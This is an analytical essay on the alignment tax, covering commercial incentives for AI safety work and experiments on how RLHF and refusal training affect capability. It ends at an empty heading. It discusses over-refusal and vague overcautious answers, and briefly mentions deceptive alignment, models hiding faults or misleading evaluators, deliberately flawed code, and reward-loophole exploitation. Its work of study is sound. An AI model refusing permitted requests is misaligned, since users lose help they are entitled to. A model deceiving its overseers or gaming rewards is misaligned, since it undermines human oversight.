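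The post's writers largely agreed. They replied that they wanted methods that draw developers away from other ways of getting similar capabilities without the safety, and that they weren't celebrating every capability gain from alignment research. In the example, such a method might bring the safe system forward by six years and the dangerous one by only one, so that the safe system arrives first. This answers the objection in principle, but far fewer methods qualify. Better sales or benchmark scores can't identify them, because a method that brought both systems forward equally would also improve sales and scores.

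### Whether an agent with two goals must do worse

A more theoretical objection is that if a sufficiently capable agent pursues goal A, aligning it to goal B as well must always make it worse at achieving A. The commenter who raised this accepted that current language models don't have a single consistent goal, but expected that very advanced systems would.

Let $A(x)$ and $B(x)$ measure how well a plan $x$ serves each goal. An agent that cares only about A chooses the plan with the highest $A(x)$. An agent that also gives B some weight $w$ chooses a plan $x^*$ that maximizes $A(x) + wB(x)$. The first agent could have chosen $x^*$ too, so

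$$A(x^*) \leq \max_x A(x)$$

An agent that pursues goal A and a second goal can at best do as well on A as an agent that pursues only A. They do equally well on A when the same plan is best for both goals.

Rosenblatt replied that developers should make other agents' interests part of the agent's own goal, so that no separate second goal holds it back. On its own, this only changes what counts as success. A rival that pursues only the original goal, without others' interests, will still do at least as well on that goal, which may be what the market rewards.

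He also suggested that important social skills might depend on an agent including others' interests in its goal. This is a better answer because the inequality assumes both agents have the same plans available and are equally good at finding the best one. If a customer gives access to company accounts only to agents with a record of respecting the customer's interests, the agent that cares only about A cannot carry out the most profitable plans. But people can understand others well without caring about them, as successful fraudsters do. If an AI system can do the same and hide its indifference, it can win the customer's trust without being aligned.

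## The case that the market leaves the hardest safety work undone

Supporters of the opposing view accept that customers will pay for some safety work, but think this mostly isn't the work that would prevent a catastrophe. They make four arguments. According to the arguments from neglect and drift, too much effort goes into safety work that pays, even if that work is good in itself. The arguments from visibility and concealment are harsher, because they imply that useful safety methods can do harm.

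### Work that companies will do anyway

Aschenbrenner argued that alignment could decide whether a company gets to deploy AGI. A forum user called Akash agreed with many of the details but was wary of the message. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had recently made the front page of the New York Times for its erratic behaviour, and Akash expected companies to spend heavily on preventing such failures even without encouragement. Akash thought the most neglected research would be the kind with no direct commercial benefit, and wanted it to get more attention.

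A system that only appears to do what customers want will sell about as well as one that really does, until they notice the difference. Akash therefore saw little commercial reason to study situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it) or deceptive alignment (a model behaving well in training while keeping other goals). A company could fix every problem that kept customers from buying its system and wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

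This argument depends on how much difference extra effort makes. Suppose two problems are equally dangerous, but customers complain about only the first. Companies have a 95% chance of solving it in time, and outside researchers could raise that to 97%. The second has a 5% chance of being solved in time, which the same effort would raise to 10%. The effort would then do two and a half times as much good on the second problem.

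Published research gives the argument some support. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. They added two approaches that academics and civil society groups had begun to explore but on which the companies had published nothing. After also considering the companies' incentives, they singled out three areas:

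- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them;
- multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from AI systems interacting with each other;
- safety by design, which aims at intrinsically safe systems, for example with formal proofs of how they will behave.

A shortage of papers could have other causes. Companies don't publish everything, and they may avoid formal proofs because nobody knows how to prove much about a large neural network. Delaney and Guest also made the judgement about incentives themselves, so it isn't independent evidence that incentives caused the gaps.

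One reader defended Aschenbrenner, saying that he was relying on governments and public pressure as well as customers, and that the resulting tests might be harder to fool than an ordinary user. Another commenter was less hopeful, arguing that basic methods get better at preventing whatever people can measure, so a future model might avoid obvious crimes while the harder problem remained unsolved. This commenter gave about a 25% chance that obvious failures would force developers to solve it, and roughly even odds that robust alignment would become the main constraint on deploying AGI. The commenter noted that Covid had drawn some attention to the danger of laboratory leaks, yet a lot of very risky virus research continued. These are guesses, but they show how much of the disagreement is about politics.

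Companies can also fail to solve problems they want solved. Microsoft presumably didn't want its chatbot on a front page, but it ended up there. The example's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that companies have a 95% chance of solving the problem that customers complain about. If the chance were only 40%, and outside help raised it to 50%, the help would do twice as much good there as on the neglected problem. Another forum user questioned whether companies have much incentive to evaluate and monitor their current models, given the pressure to release the next one quickly.

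*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano's defence of his early work, suggests a deeper problem with dividing safety work into profitable and neglected parts. More ambitious proposals such as debate share many technical components with RLHF, especially a reward learned from an overseer's expensive judgements. Without a working version of RLHF, researchers would also have struggled to persuade anyone that it might eventually fail in some speculative way.

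This is a good reason for safety researchers to have built RLHF, but a weaker reason for them to keep refining it after companies have hired people to do so. They might still contribute by pursuing a standard that a product doesn't need. One forum user gave the example of Redwood, an AI safety research group, which tried to get a reward model's error rate extremely low. People working on capabilities might not have tried this.

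### Researchers who drift towards the product

According to the drift argument, many safety researchers at a company will end up doing commercially useful work even if the company leaves them free to work on problems that don't pay.

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* compares interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, to the space race, which at its peak took 4.4% of the US federal budget. It points out that landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, so scientists could work enthusiastically on exploration while the government got missile technology. The writer suspects that interpretability has come to dominate alignment research for a similar reason, since a company that can see inside its models may find ways to make them more capable.

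The analogy is historically shaky. One commenter pointed out that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and NASA tended to adapt existing military rockets rather than the military adapting NASA's. Another added that satellites turned out to have important military uses, but space suits and life support did not. A third thought Apollo's main aim was to impress neutral countries with the American system. The government could have had a political motive for the program without much need for the technology.

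Interpretability may also be popular for more practical reasons. Unlike much of alignment research, it offers well-defined projects with quick feedback, and it teaches skills valuable in ordinary machine-learning jobs. The post's writer accepted that reasons like these could be the main ones. Whether companies have absorbed interpretability is a separate question.

The general mechanism is easier to believe than the example. One commenter sympathetic to it described how researchers worried about extinction can end up following commercial incentives. Some do so knowingly, because useful work goes into the product and gets more support, and they may want their company to succeed. Others don't notice, because managers back a useful line of research and people come to believe it reduces the danger more than it does. Some researchers agree that their work doesn't directly reduce the risk, but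 have a more complicated story about why it helps.

The same commenter nevertheless guessed that direct commercial value is the reason for less than half of the work done by safety staff whose stated focus is preventing an AI takeover. The commenter based this guess on personal experience and on thinking about what these teams do. Companies also fund safety teams to reassure employees, recruits and the public, and to reduce the cost of regulation. Teams funded for these reasons can do research that no customer wants, but a company that funds research for its reputation has little reason to check whether the research reduces the danger.

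For researchers to drift towards useful work, companies must also be able to recognise it. In the discussion of the rocket analogy, one person argued that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had changed the way many people think about deep learning, and so had probably improved capabilities in ways that are hard to trace. Someone else replied that companies tend to underfund work with this kind of benefit because nobody can say which project deserves the credit. Good leaders can sometimes correct for this by investing for the long term but, according to the reply to that point, even very good leaders have such vision in only a few areas. On this account, researchers drift towards work whose benefit to the company a manager can see, and some useful safety research is as neglected as research the company has no use for.

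### A criticism from outside the debate on extinction

Jessica Dai makes a similar complaint in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, but she doesn't share the safety community's view of the danger. She argues that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". RLHF is almost perfectly suited to a company that wants a better product, and she compares it to the focus groups that marketers have long used.

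She doesn't accuse the researchers of insincerity, and she thinks most people at OpenAI are not there purely for money. But an organization's objectives differ from those of its employees, and revenue will always influence its decisions, including its choice of values. Anthropic's marketing emphasizes helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Values like these are easier to specify for a generally useful chatbot than values that would prevent a catastrophe, and roughly averaging people's opinions is easier than dealing with their disagreements.

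Dai finds it "a bit too coincidental" that the main lines of alignment research are so good for products. But research that aims to get AI to do what people want should have some overlap with product work. Christiano also began working on RLHF full-time at OpenAI in 2017, about five years before ChatGPT, so demand for chatbots can't explain why he chose the method. It may well explain, however, why RLHF later received so much more investment than other ideas.

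The work she thinks is missing differs from what Akash had in mind. In her view, AI can cause a catastrophe only if people decide to hand it important decisions or control over resources such as the power grid. She thinks preventing that takes knowledge of how institutions use algorithms in courts and hospitals, and she wants historians, sociologists and activists involved as well as computer scientists. If a company moved half its staff from chatbots to research on deceptive alignment, it would address Akash's complaint but not most of hers. She accepts that alignment research is worth doing and that OpenAI and Anthropic could build products and prevent long-term harm at once, but she thinks their incentives make it likely enough that they won't.

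### Problems that leaders can see

The visibility argument comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well allow deployment anyway. He says the two categories simplify what is really a spectrum.

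If legible problems are holding back deployment, solving them brings it forward. Suppose companies would take six years to solve the last legible problem, and an illegible one needs eight. Without help, they deploy the system two years too early. If safety researchers help them solve the legible problem in four years, they deploy it four years too early. If the researchers instead make the illegible problem legible, leaders wait until year eight. This is why Wei Dai considers making a problem legible almost as good as solving it, and why he thinks work on highly legible problems may make extinction more likely.

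Wei Dai's examples of legible problems include models that help terrorists build biological weapons and, for Elon Musk's company xAI, models that seem "woke". Illegible problems are harder to illustrate, since most readers would dismiss a real example. His follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes the risk that AI systems might concentrate power by coordinating very well, and the need for AI to be competent at philosophy before people rely on it for safety research. A commenter on the follow-up wrote that alignment work at AI companies is almost by definition work on legible problems. If so, drift would keep moving researchers toward the problems he least wants them to solve.

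Aschenbrenner starts from much the same premise, that recognised safety problems will hold back deployment, but he wants companies to solve those problems so that they can deploy. Wei Dai considers this dangerous if other problems are still unsolved when the companies deploy.

Several commenters rejected the premise that safety problems hold back deployment. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. Wei Dai replied that his argument would still apply to whichever problems do hold back deployment. He is right, but this could make his argument much narrower. If leaders would release a system even though it helps terrorists, fixing that fault makes the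 system safer without bringing its release forward.

Wei Dai anticipated a reply, based on Christiano's defence of RLHF, that solving some less legible problems requires solving legible ones first. He questioned how strong this dependence is and asked whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on.

Christiano also argues against avoiding RLHF to slow AI down, which he compares to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous, because only then can they study realistic failures. If he is right, an extra year now is worth less than one later. But Wei Dai's illegible problems include philosophical ones that people can study without an advanced model, and an extra year now may be just as useful for those.

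Problems can also become more legible without a campaign to make them so. One commenter suggested that many safety researchers expect problems to become obvious as AI improves, and so try to have solutions ready for when companies want them. Another noted that trying to solve a half-understood problem is often a good way to help others understand it. Both points support some direct work on problems that leaders don't yet see clearly, but offer less support for work on problems that every company already recognises.

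### Faults that training hides

One commenter on Wei Dai's post was not very worried about progress giving people false confidence, and was more concerned that people often solve legible problems in ways that make illegible ones worse, with RLHF as the central example. AE Studio's post on a negative alignment tax had already prompted a longer exchange about this second concern, the concealment argument.

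The critic there argued that RLHF trains models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad. A researcher who judges alignment by looking for such actions will then find few, even if the model has other problems, and so will become optimistic and stop working on the real problem.

In the milder version of this argument, suppose a model has 100 faults, of which people can see 60, and training removes 54 of the visible ones. An observer who counts only visible faults reports a 90% improvement, but the total has fallen by 54%, to 46. The observer is overconfident, though the model is still much better. In the stronger version, training hides some of those 54 faults instead of removing them. If 20 survive in a form that people no longer notice, the hidden faults rise from 40 to 60 even though the total falls to 66. Whether the model is now safer depends on how much worse a hidden fault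 is than a visible one.

Jessica Dai's essay contains a small example of a fault that survives training. She asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. One called her Mei Ling and the other Mei Chen, and both made her shy, studious and frustrated by her parents' high expectations. The companies had trained the models not to be offensive, but a stereotype remained. The example supports the milder claim that training leaves some faults in place. Nothing suggests that training made the stereotype harder to find, since Dai found it with one question.

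AE Studio's writers replied that they had never taken RLHF as a sign that alignment was going well overall, but they still thought the behaviour of current models mattered. Without methods like RLHF, they argued, a leading model might explain how to make anthrax to anyone who asked, and misuse on that scale could be catastrophic. The critic saw misuse as part of the usual mix of good and bad from new technology, and wanted to judge RLHF by its effects on society. The critic argued that developers could use it to train either a moderator that removes spam or a persuasive spambot, and that the spambot would be easier to train. In a longer post, *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, the critic stands by the "spirit" of the title but concedes that someone else would probably have invented RLHF anyway.

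Christiano responds to the concealment argument by noting that developers can still train models without RLHF and study them. They can also train a model with a weak overseer and have a stronger one check its answers, which would reveal faults the weak overseer missed. He thinks RLHF makes realistic failures easier to produce for study, including models that mislead the people judging them. This answers fairly well the worry that hidden faults become impossible to investigate, but it depends on somebody investigating them, and a company whose customers are satisfied may not bother.

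He also doubts that leaving faults visible would lead to deeper solutions. Most problems that RLHF can fix also have cruder fixes, and a company without RLHF would probably have tried those before considering anything more fundamental.

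## Did the safety part of training make models more useful?

RLHF teaches a model at least two things, to answer requests well and to refuse harmful ones, though supporters and critics of a negative alignment tax often discuss it as a single method. AE Studio argued that GPT-4 is far more useful and far more aligned than its base model, the opposite of what we would expect if the alignment tax were positive. But post-training as a whole can make a model more useful even if teaching it to refuse makes it less useful.

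### Separating helpfulness from harmlessness

Seth Herd, the commenter who gave the example of an agent that checks its plans, applied the same reasoning to RLHF. He accepted that the tax on creating the model might be negative, because raters without detailed instructions will probably reward both helpful and ethical answers, so leaving the ethics out would take extra work. But he expected a positive tax on using the model, because users often complain about refusals. He very much doubted that telling raters to reward only helpfulness would make the model less capable, and thought it would probably make it more capable.

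Another commenter went further, saying that learning to answer requests arguably makes a model more useful and more dangerous, while learning to refuse some of them makes it slightly less useful and less dangerous. On this view, the part of RLHF that customers pay for doesn't make models safer.

If developers can keep the helpfulness ratings and drop the harmlessness ratings, it is hard to defend AE Studio's reply that the capability gain in RLHF is an essential part of the alignment gain.

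Testing Herd's objection requires three models. Let $S_0$ be the base model's score, $S_H$ the score after training only for helpfulness, and $S_{HH}$ the score after training for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The total tax is

$$S_0 - S_{HH} = (S_0 - S_H) + (S_H - S_{HH})$$

The total alignment tax is the tax of helpfulness training plus the tax of adding harmlessness. AE Studio's comparison of GPT-4 with its base model gives only this total. Herd objects that adding harmlessness makes the model less useful, so its tax is positive.

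A base model is also a poor baseline for this comparison. As a third commenter noted, an AI that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so teaching it to follow them improves both qualities. The commenter's example of a real alignment tax was a base model that sometimes writes professional-quality code with a deliberate hidden flaw, and an RLHF version that reliably writes novice-level code without such a flaw.

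### What InstructGPT's training rewarded

InstructGPT provides the best-known evidence that alignment training can make a model more useful. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers compare answers to prompts from customers whose data they had left out of training. The labellers preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

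The training took less than 2% of the computation used for pretraining, as OpenAI had announced. For the largest model, supervised training took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day.) These figures leave out the labellers' pay and the experimental runs, which helps explain why Leike's estimate of the full development cost was higher.

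Most of this result belongs in the first bracket, however. When a request was potentially harmful, the labellers who produced the training data prioritised helpfulness. The researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. They described the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation.

In tests of toxic language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The training had made the model better at doing what it was told, whether or not that was safe. The model trained only on written demonstrations was the least toxic of all, but labellers liked its answers least in this test, possibly because many were very short or degenerate.

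Truthfulness is a better candidate for a safety improvement with a negative tax. On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A customer who wants a summary has an obvious reason to prefer the first. But the researchers had also told labellers to reward humility, and suspected this was why the model hedged too much. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. (GPT-3 had claimed that a pumpkin is a strong magnet.)

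### The benchmark losses and their repair

RLHF lowered some benchmark scores even without refusal training. Ouyang and colleagues found losses on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation; and on French-to-English translation. They called these losses an alignment tax, and the result shows that helpfulness training can cause one too.

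Their repair was to mix some of GPT-3's original training into the reinforcement learning. In simplified form, the model learned to maximize

$$\text{reward} - \beta \times \text{drift} + \gamma \times \text{fit to pretraining text}$$

The reward comes from the model of labellers' preferences. Drift measures how far the language model's answers have moved from those it gave before reinforcement learning, and the last term measures how well the language model still predicts ordinary text. The numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights of the second and third terms.

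Adding the last term reduced all the performance losses and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, and it barely changed how much labellers liked the answers. The model still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Increasing $\beta$ instead, to keep the model closer to its starting point, lowered the reward significantly and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores.

These losses mattered less to customers than the benchmarks suggest. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in the researchers' data, compared with about 18% for classification and question answering. The researchers also trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

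### Anthropic's two sets of ratings

A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, came closer to the comparison needed to assess Herd's objection. The Anthropic team collected separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with a task and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply, which training then discouraged.

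The researchers tested models of different sizes after training them on both kinds of rating. Small models had what the researchers called severe alignment taxes, scoring lower on a wide range of benchmarks. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when they answered without examples, and did about as well as before when they were given some. Askell and colleagues had similarly found that their milder method helped larger models more.

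Examples show a base model what sort of answer a test requires. If the gain disappears once the base model has them, the training probably helped the large models mainly by teaching them to recognise what sort of answer a question requires, which is a gain in helpfulness. The same explanation fits the programming results. RLHF improved the scores of models already specialised in code, although the ratings involved no code, and Bai and colleagues attributed this to better general instruction following.

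The advantage of size may be somewhat exaggerated. The crowdworkers had mostly talked to 52-billion-parameter models, so the ratings suited large models best. The multiple-choice format also tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

Bai and colleagues concluded that RLHF barely reduces the capabilities of large models. But their benchmark results compare the base model with a model trained to be both helpful and harmless, so they again measure only the total alignment tax, not the effect of the safety training alone.

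The conflict between the two goals also appeared in the preference models, which score answers during RLHF. The researchers trained these models on 42,000 comparisons, varying the share about helpfulness from none to all in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one goal did much worse than chance on the other. It would have scored about 50% if the goals were unrelated, so the two sets of ratings often favoured opposite kinds of answer. Models trained on a mixture could learn both goals, and larger ones were less sensitive to the exact proportions.

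The conflict also appeared in the assistants themselves. Early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers thought they had trained these versions too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and probably gets a high harmlessness score, so training does little to push the model toward subtler replies.

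Some of this tax came from how the researchers collected their data. Because crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply, the model learned what to avoid but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. The researchers wanted to collect examples in which the assistant explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. In the meantime, they reduced the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training.

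Bai and colleagues also trained assistants for helpfulness alone. People found it far easier to make these behave harmfully, while the assistants trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness were still very helpful. This suggests that harmlessness can have a low tax in a large model, but not that the tax is negative. Bai and colleagues argued that there was little reason to deploy a model without alignment training. Their argument is convincing if the alternative is a base model, but a company that cares only about helpfulness could deploy the helpful-only assistant instead.

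### Safety training after reasoning training

Reinforcement learning teaches many newer models to reason at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when developers add safety training after that stage. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times.

They compared two sets of examples. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal. SafeChain contains long reasoning about the question before the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three mathematics and science tests, and the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that led to a harmful answer, as judged by a separate moderation model.

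| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, more than the model had gained from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. For every ten-point drop in the harm score, accuracy fell by about 5.2 points with DirectRefusal and 2.4 with SafeChain.

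Not all of this should be attributed to safety. Training a model on examples that repeat the same few words of reasoning before a refusal may teach it to stop reasoning early, including on mathematics problems. SafeChain's smaller loss fits this explanation, though training on SafeChain also left the model less safe than training on DirectRefusal did. Neither dataset included ordinary questions, so Huang and colleagues didn't test the kind of mixing that had reversed most of InstructGPT's losses. They also used supervised training in what they called a simplified pipeline, inspired by DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek described using reinforcement learning to improve R1's helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining its reasoning.

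SafeChain's results varied a lot between models. On a reasoning model from DeepSeek, it lowered GPQA accuracy by only one point and harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggested that the accuracy loss was small because SafeChain's examples had come from a related DeepSeek model. On a third model, LIMO, it lowered accuracy by eight points, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. DirectRefusal greatly reduced harmful answers in both models but lowered accuracy by about 15 points in each.

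In one example from Huang and colleagues, safety training made a model less capable without making it safer. They asked for the Spanish "F-word", a question they classed as harmful. The original reasoning model found a suitable word. After training on SafeChain, the model still didn't refuse, but its answer was wrong. Many users would regard refusing this question as over-refusal.

The table also shows that capability training made the model less safe, with harmful answers rising from 16.7% to 60.4% when it learned to reason. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparable result. On one test, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes instead of doing the task 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. A developer who adds reasoning may therefore need extra safety training just to return to the earlier level of safety. The SafeChain version of s1.1-32B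 was much more accurate than the model before reasoning training, but it also gave harmful answers almost twice as often.

### Alignment data in pretraining

Safety training can come before the final stage of training and can teach something other than refusals. *Alignment Pretraining* used synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems. Models lost an average of 2 to 4 points on capability tests, but results varied widely between tests and between versions of the method.

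When the researchers included the documents throughout training, accuracy on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 85% to 74%. On PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, it fell from 66% to 55%. When they added the documents only near the end of training, ARC Easy accuracy fell by two points and scores on school mathematics rose by one or two points. Instruction following barely changed in any version.

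Removing most discussion of AI from the training text also reduced misaligned choices, from 45% to 31%, and lowered the average capability score by only one point. Adding good examples lowered the score more but reduced misaligned choices to 9%.

It isn't clear how much of the capability loss comes from the subject of the documents. The developers of the original text collection had tuned it to do well on several of these benchmarks, and the researchers suggested that adding almost anything else might lower the scores. A model trained with the same amount of synthetic text on an unrelated subject would help settle this, but their capability comparison doesn't include one.

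### Removing the part of training that does damage

Sun and colleagues tried to reduce the tax by changing how safety training updates the model. Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, each based on a gradient, the direction that changes the result fastest. A step that improves safety may also change parameters the model needs for other tasks.

Their method first calculates gradients on a few hundred examples of general abilities, such as being helpful and answering truthfully. It then removes from each safety gradient $g$ the part that points along those directions:

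$$\tilde{g} = g - \sum_j (g \cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

Here the $u_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the gradients for general abilities. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the safety gradient is $(3, 4)$, and the gradient for general ability points along $(1, 0)$. The method removes the 3 and leaves $(0, 4)$, so the step changes only the second parameter.

This protection is approximate. It holds for small steps and only for abilities the examples represent, and the important directions change during training. When the researchers didn't recalculate them, the model scored no better on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, than it did without the method.

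For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary safety training in two stages lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 64.3 to 51.9. With the projection, the score was 64.0, so the tax on this test fell from 12.4 points to 0.4. The model also resisted harmful requests about as well as after ordinary safety training. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the projection reduced the tax on IFEval from 24.0 points to 9.6, but the model lost some of the safety gain. Its score on WildChat, a safety test, was 45.8 with the projection and 59.4 without it.

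The method also lengthened supervised safety training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. It therefore replaces some of the performance tax with a development tax, though a large company could probably manage the extra training time. Mixing in 10,000 general examples, which is closer to InstructGPT's repair, lengthened training to 4 hours 5 minutes. In the two-stage training of the Qwen model, it also reduced the WildChat score from 65.8 to 35.2.

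Sun and colleagues report an average gain, which rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for the Qwen model. This average combines safety scores with capability scores, so it can be positive even when general ability falls, and a positive value is not enough to show a negative tax. On the separate capability tests, the projection mostly brings the model back towards its starting scores. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, finished about one point above its starting score on both IFEval and MMLU, but gains this small call for caution. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, in which only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

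### Worse answers as well as refusals

Safety training can make a model's answers worse even when it doesn't make the model refuse more often. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares safety-trained models with unaligned ones in several languages, using tests built around harmless questions that look harmful. On the hardest of these, OR-Bench-Hard, additional refusals accounted for most of the loss in usefulness. On XSTest and the ordinary version of OR-Bench, the two kinds of model refused at nearly the same rate in most settings, but the safety-trained models still gave substantially worse answers.

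Vague or overcautious answers are a harder part of the alignment tax to remove than unnecessary refusals. A developer can look for those refusals and train against them, but a vague answer is harder to detect, and the user may never find out that a better one was possible.

*EvalSafetyGap* warns that studies of the alignment tax measure different aspects of the trade-off. InstructGPT's 85% is how often its outputs were preferred to a base model's, while the 30.9 points lost with DirectRefusal are a drop in accuracy relative to a reasoning model. These figures can't be added together to show whether alignment makes models more useful overall.

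### Which parts had a negative tax

Training a model to follow instructions had a strongly negative alignment tax when people judged the answers, even for the smallest version of InstructGPT. Benchmark results depended more on the model's size and the test. Bai and colleagues found gains in models with 13 billion parameters or more and losses in small ones, although they also trained their models to be harmless. Even the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored lower on some tests after training. Training models to invent fewer facts probably has a negative tax too, at least for tasks such as summarizing, but labellers rewarded it together with other qualities they liked, so its separate contribution is unknown.

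Herd's objection holds up well for harmlessness. The tax appears to be low when a large model learns helpfulness and harmlessness together, but it can be very high when developers add narrow refusal training at the end. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the reasoning models that lost so much accuracy had 32 billion parameters, more than some of the models that gained in Anthropic's experiments. The choice of examples and the order of training must matter too. Synthetic documents in pretraining reduced performance by a few points, and gradient projection made the tax of later safety training smaller but usually not negative.

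The 2025 and 2026 experiments on reasoning, pretraining and gradient projection used models with between half a billion and 32 billion parameters, so their figures may not hold for the largest commercial models. They also measured performance, which is only part of usefulness. A company with a public chatbot may prefer a model that refuses to insult its customers, even if that model does slightly worse on every benchmark. Harmlessness training could then make a model less capable but more useful. To test this, researchers would have to offer customers a helpful-only assistant and one trained to be both helpful and harmless, and see which they paid for.

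## How RLHF passed from safety research into products

RLHF is the main test of the absorption claim, because safety researchers adapted it to modern AI and the large developers now use it or a close variant. Its history fits the claim about adoption fairly well, but the evidence about credit and ownership is weaker.

### From backflips to summaries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing the agents a score. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The agent learned from a reward model fitted to these choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 judgements, which a person made in less than an hour. The researchers got a less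 elegant flip from a reward formula they had spent two hours writing by hand.

OpenAI presented this as a step towards safe AI, because a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. It called the work representative of its safety team's work, which included collaborating with DeepMind's safety team. Christiano and colleagues also had a practical motive. Reinforcement learning had mostly succeeded where the goal was easy to specify, and they thought overcoming this limit would greatly expand its impact. On some tasks, agents trained on human feedback even did better than those trained on the real score.

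Safety researchers didn't invent the idea of learning from human feedback. Christiano and colleagues (2017) cited a long line of work on learning from human ratings, and wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) traces the idea back to TAMER, a 2008 system in which people scored an agent's actions. The 2017 team's main contribution was to make the approach work with deep learning, using feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

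Christiano explains why he worked on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. They had little interest in the approach's deeper problems, such as how people can evaluate the consequences of an AI's actions. He wanted to get others interested in those problems and make it possible to work on them. He had considered simulating the human feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real feedback would be more compelling.

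Christiano hoped to have a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but his schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate, built a larger team to do the work. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied RLHF to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They used 5,000 comparisons to teach it to continue stories in a chosen style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. OpenAI said in *Fine-tuning GPT-2* that its motive was to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans".

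*Learning to summarize with human feedback* followed in 2020. OpenAI described the project as part of its safety work, but said its short-term aim was to test whether human feedback could improve performance on useful tasks. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those from a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. OpenAI concluded that for a specific task the method was more cost-effective than building a larger model. It was thus claiming something like a negative alignment tax before the method had reached a product.

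### From the laboratory to customers

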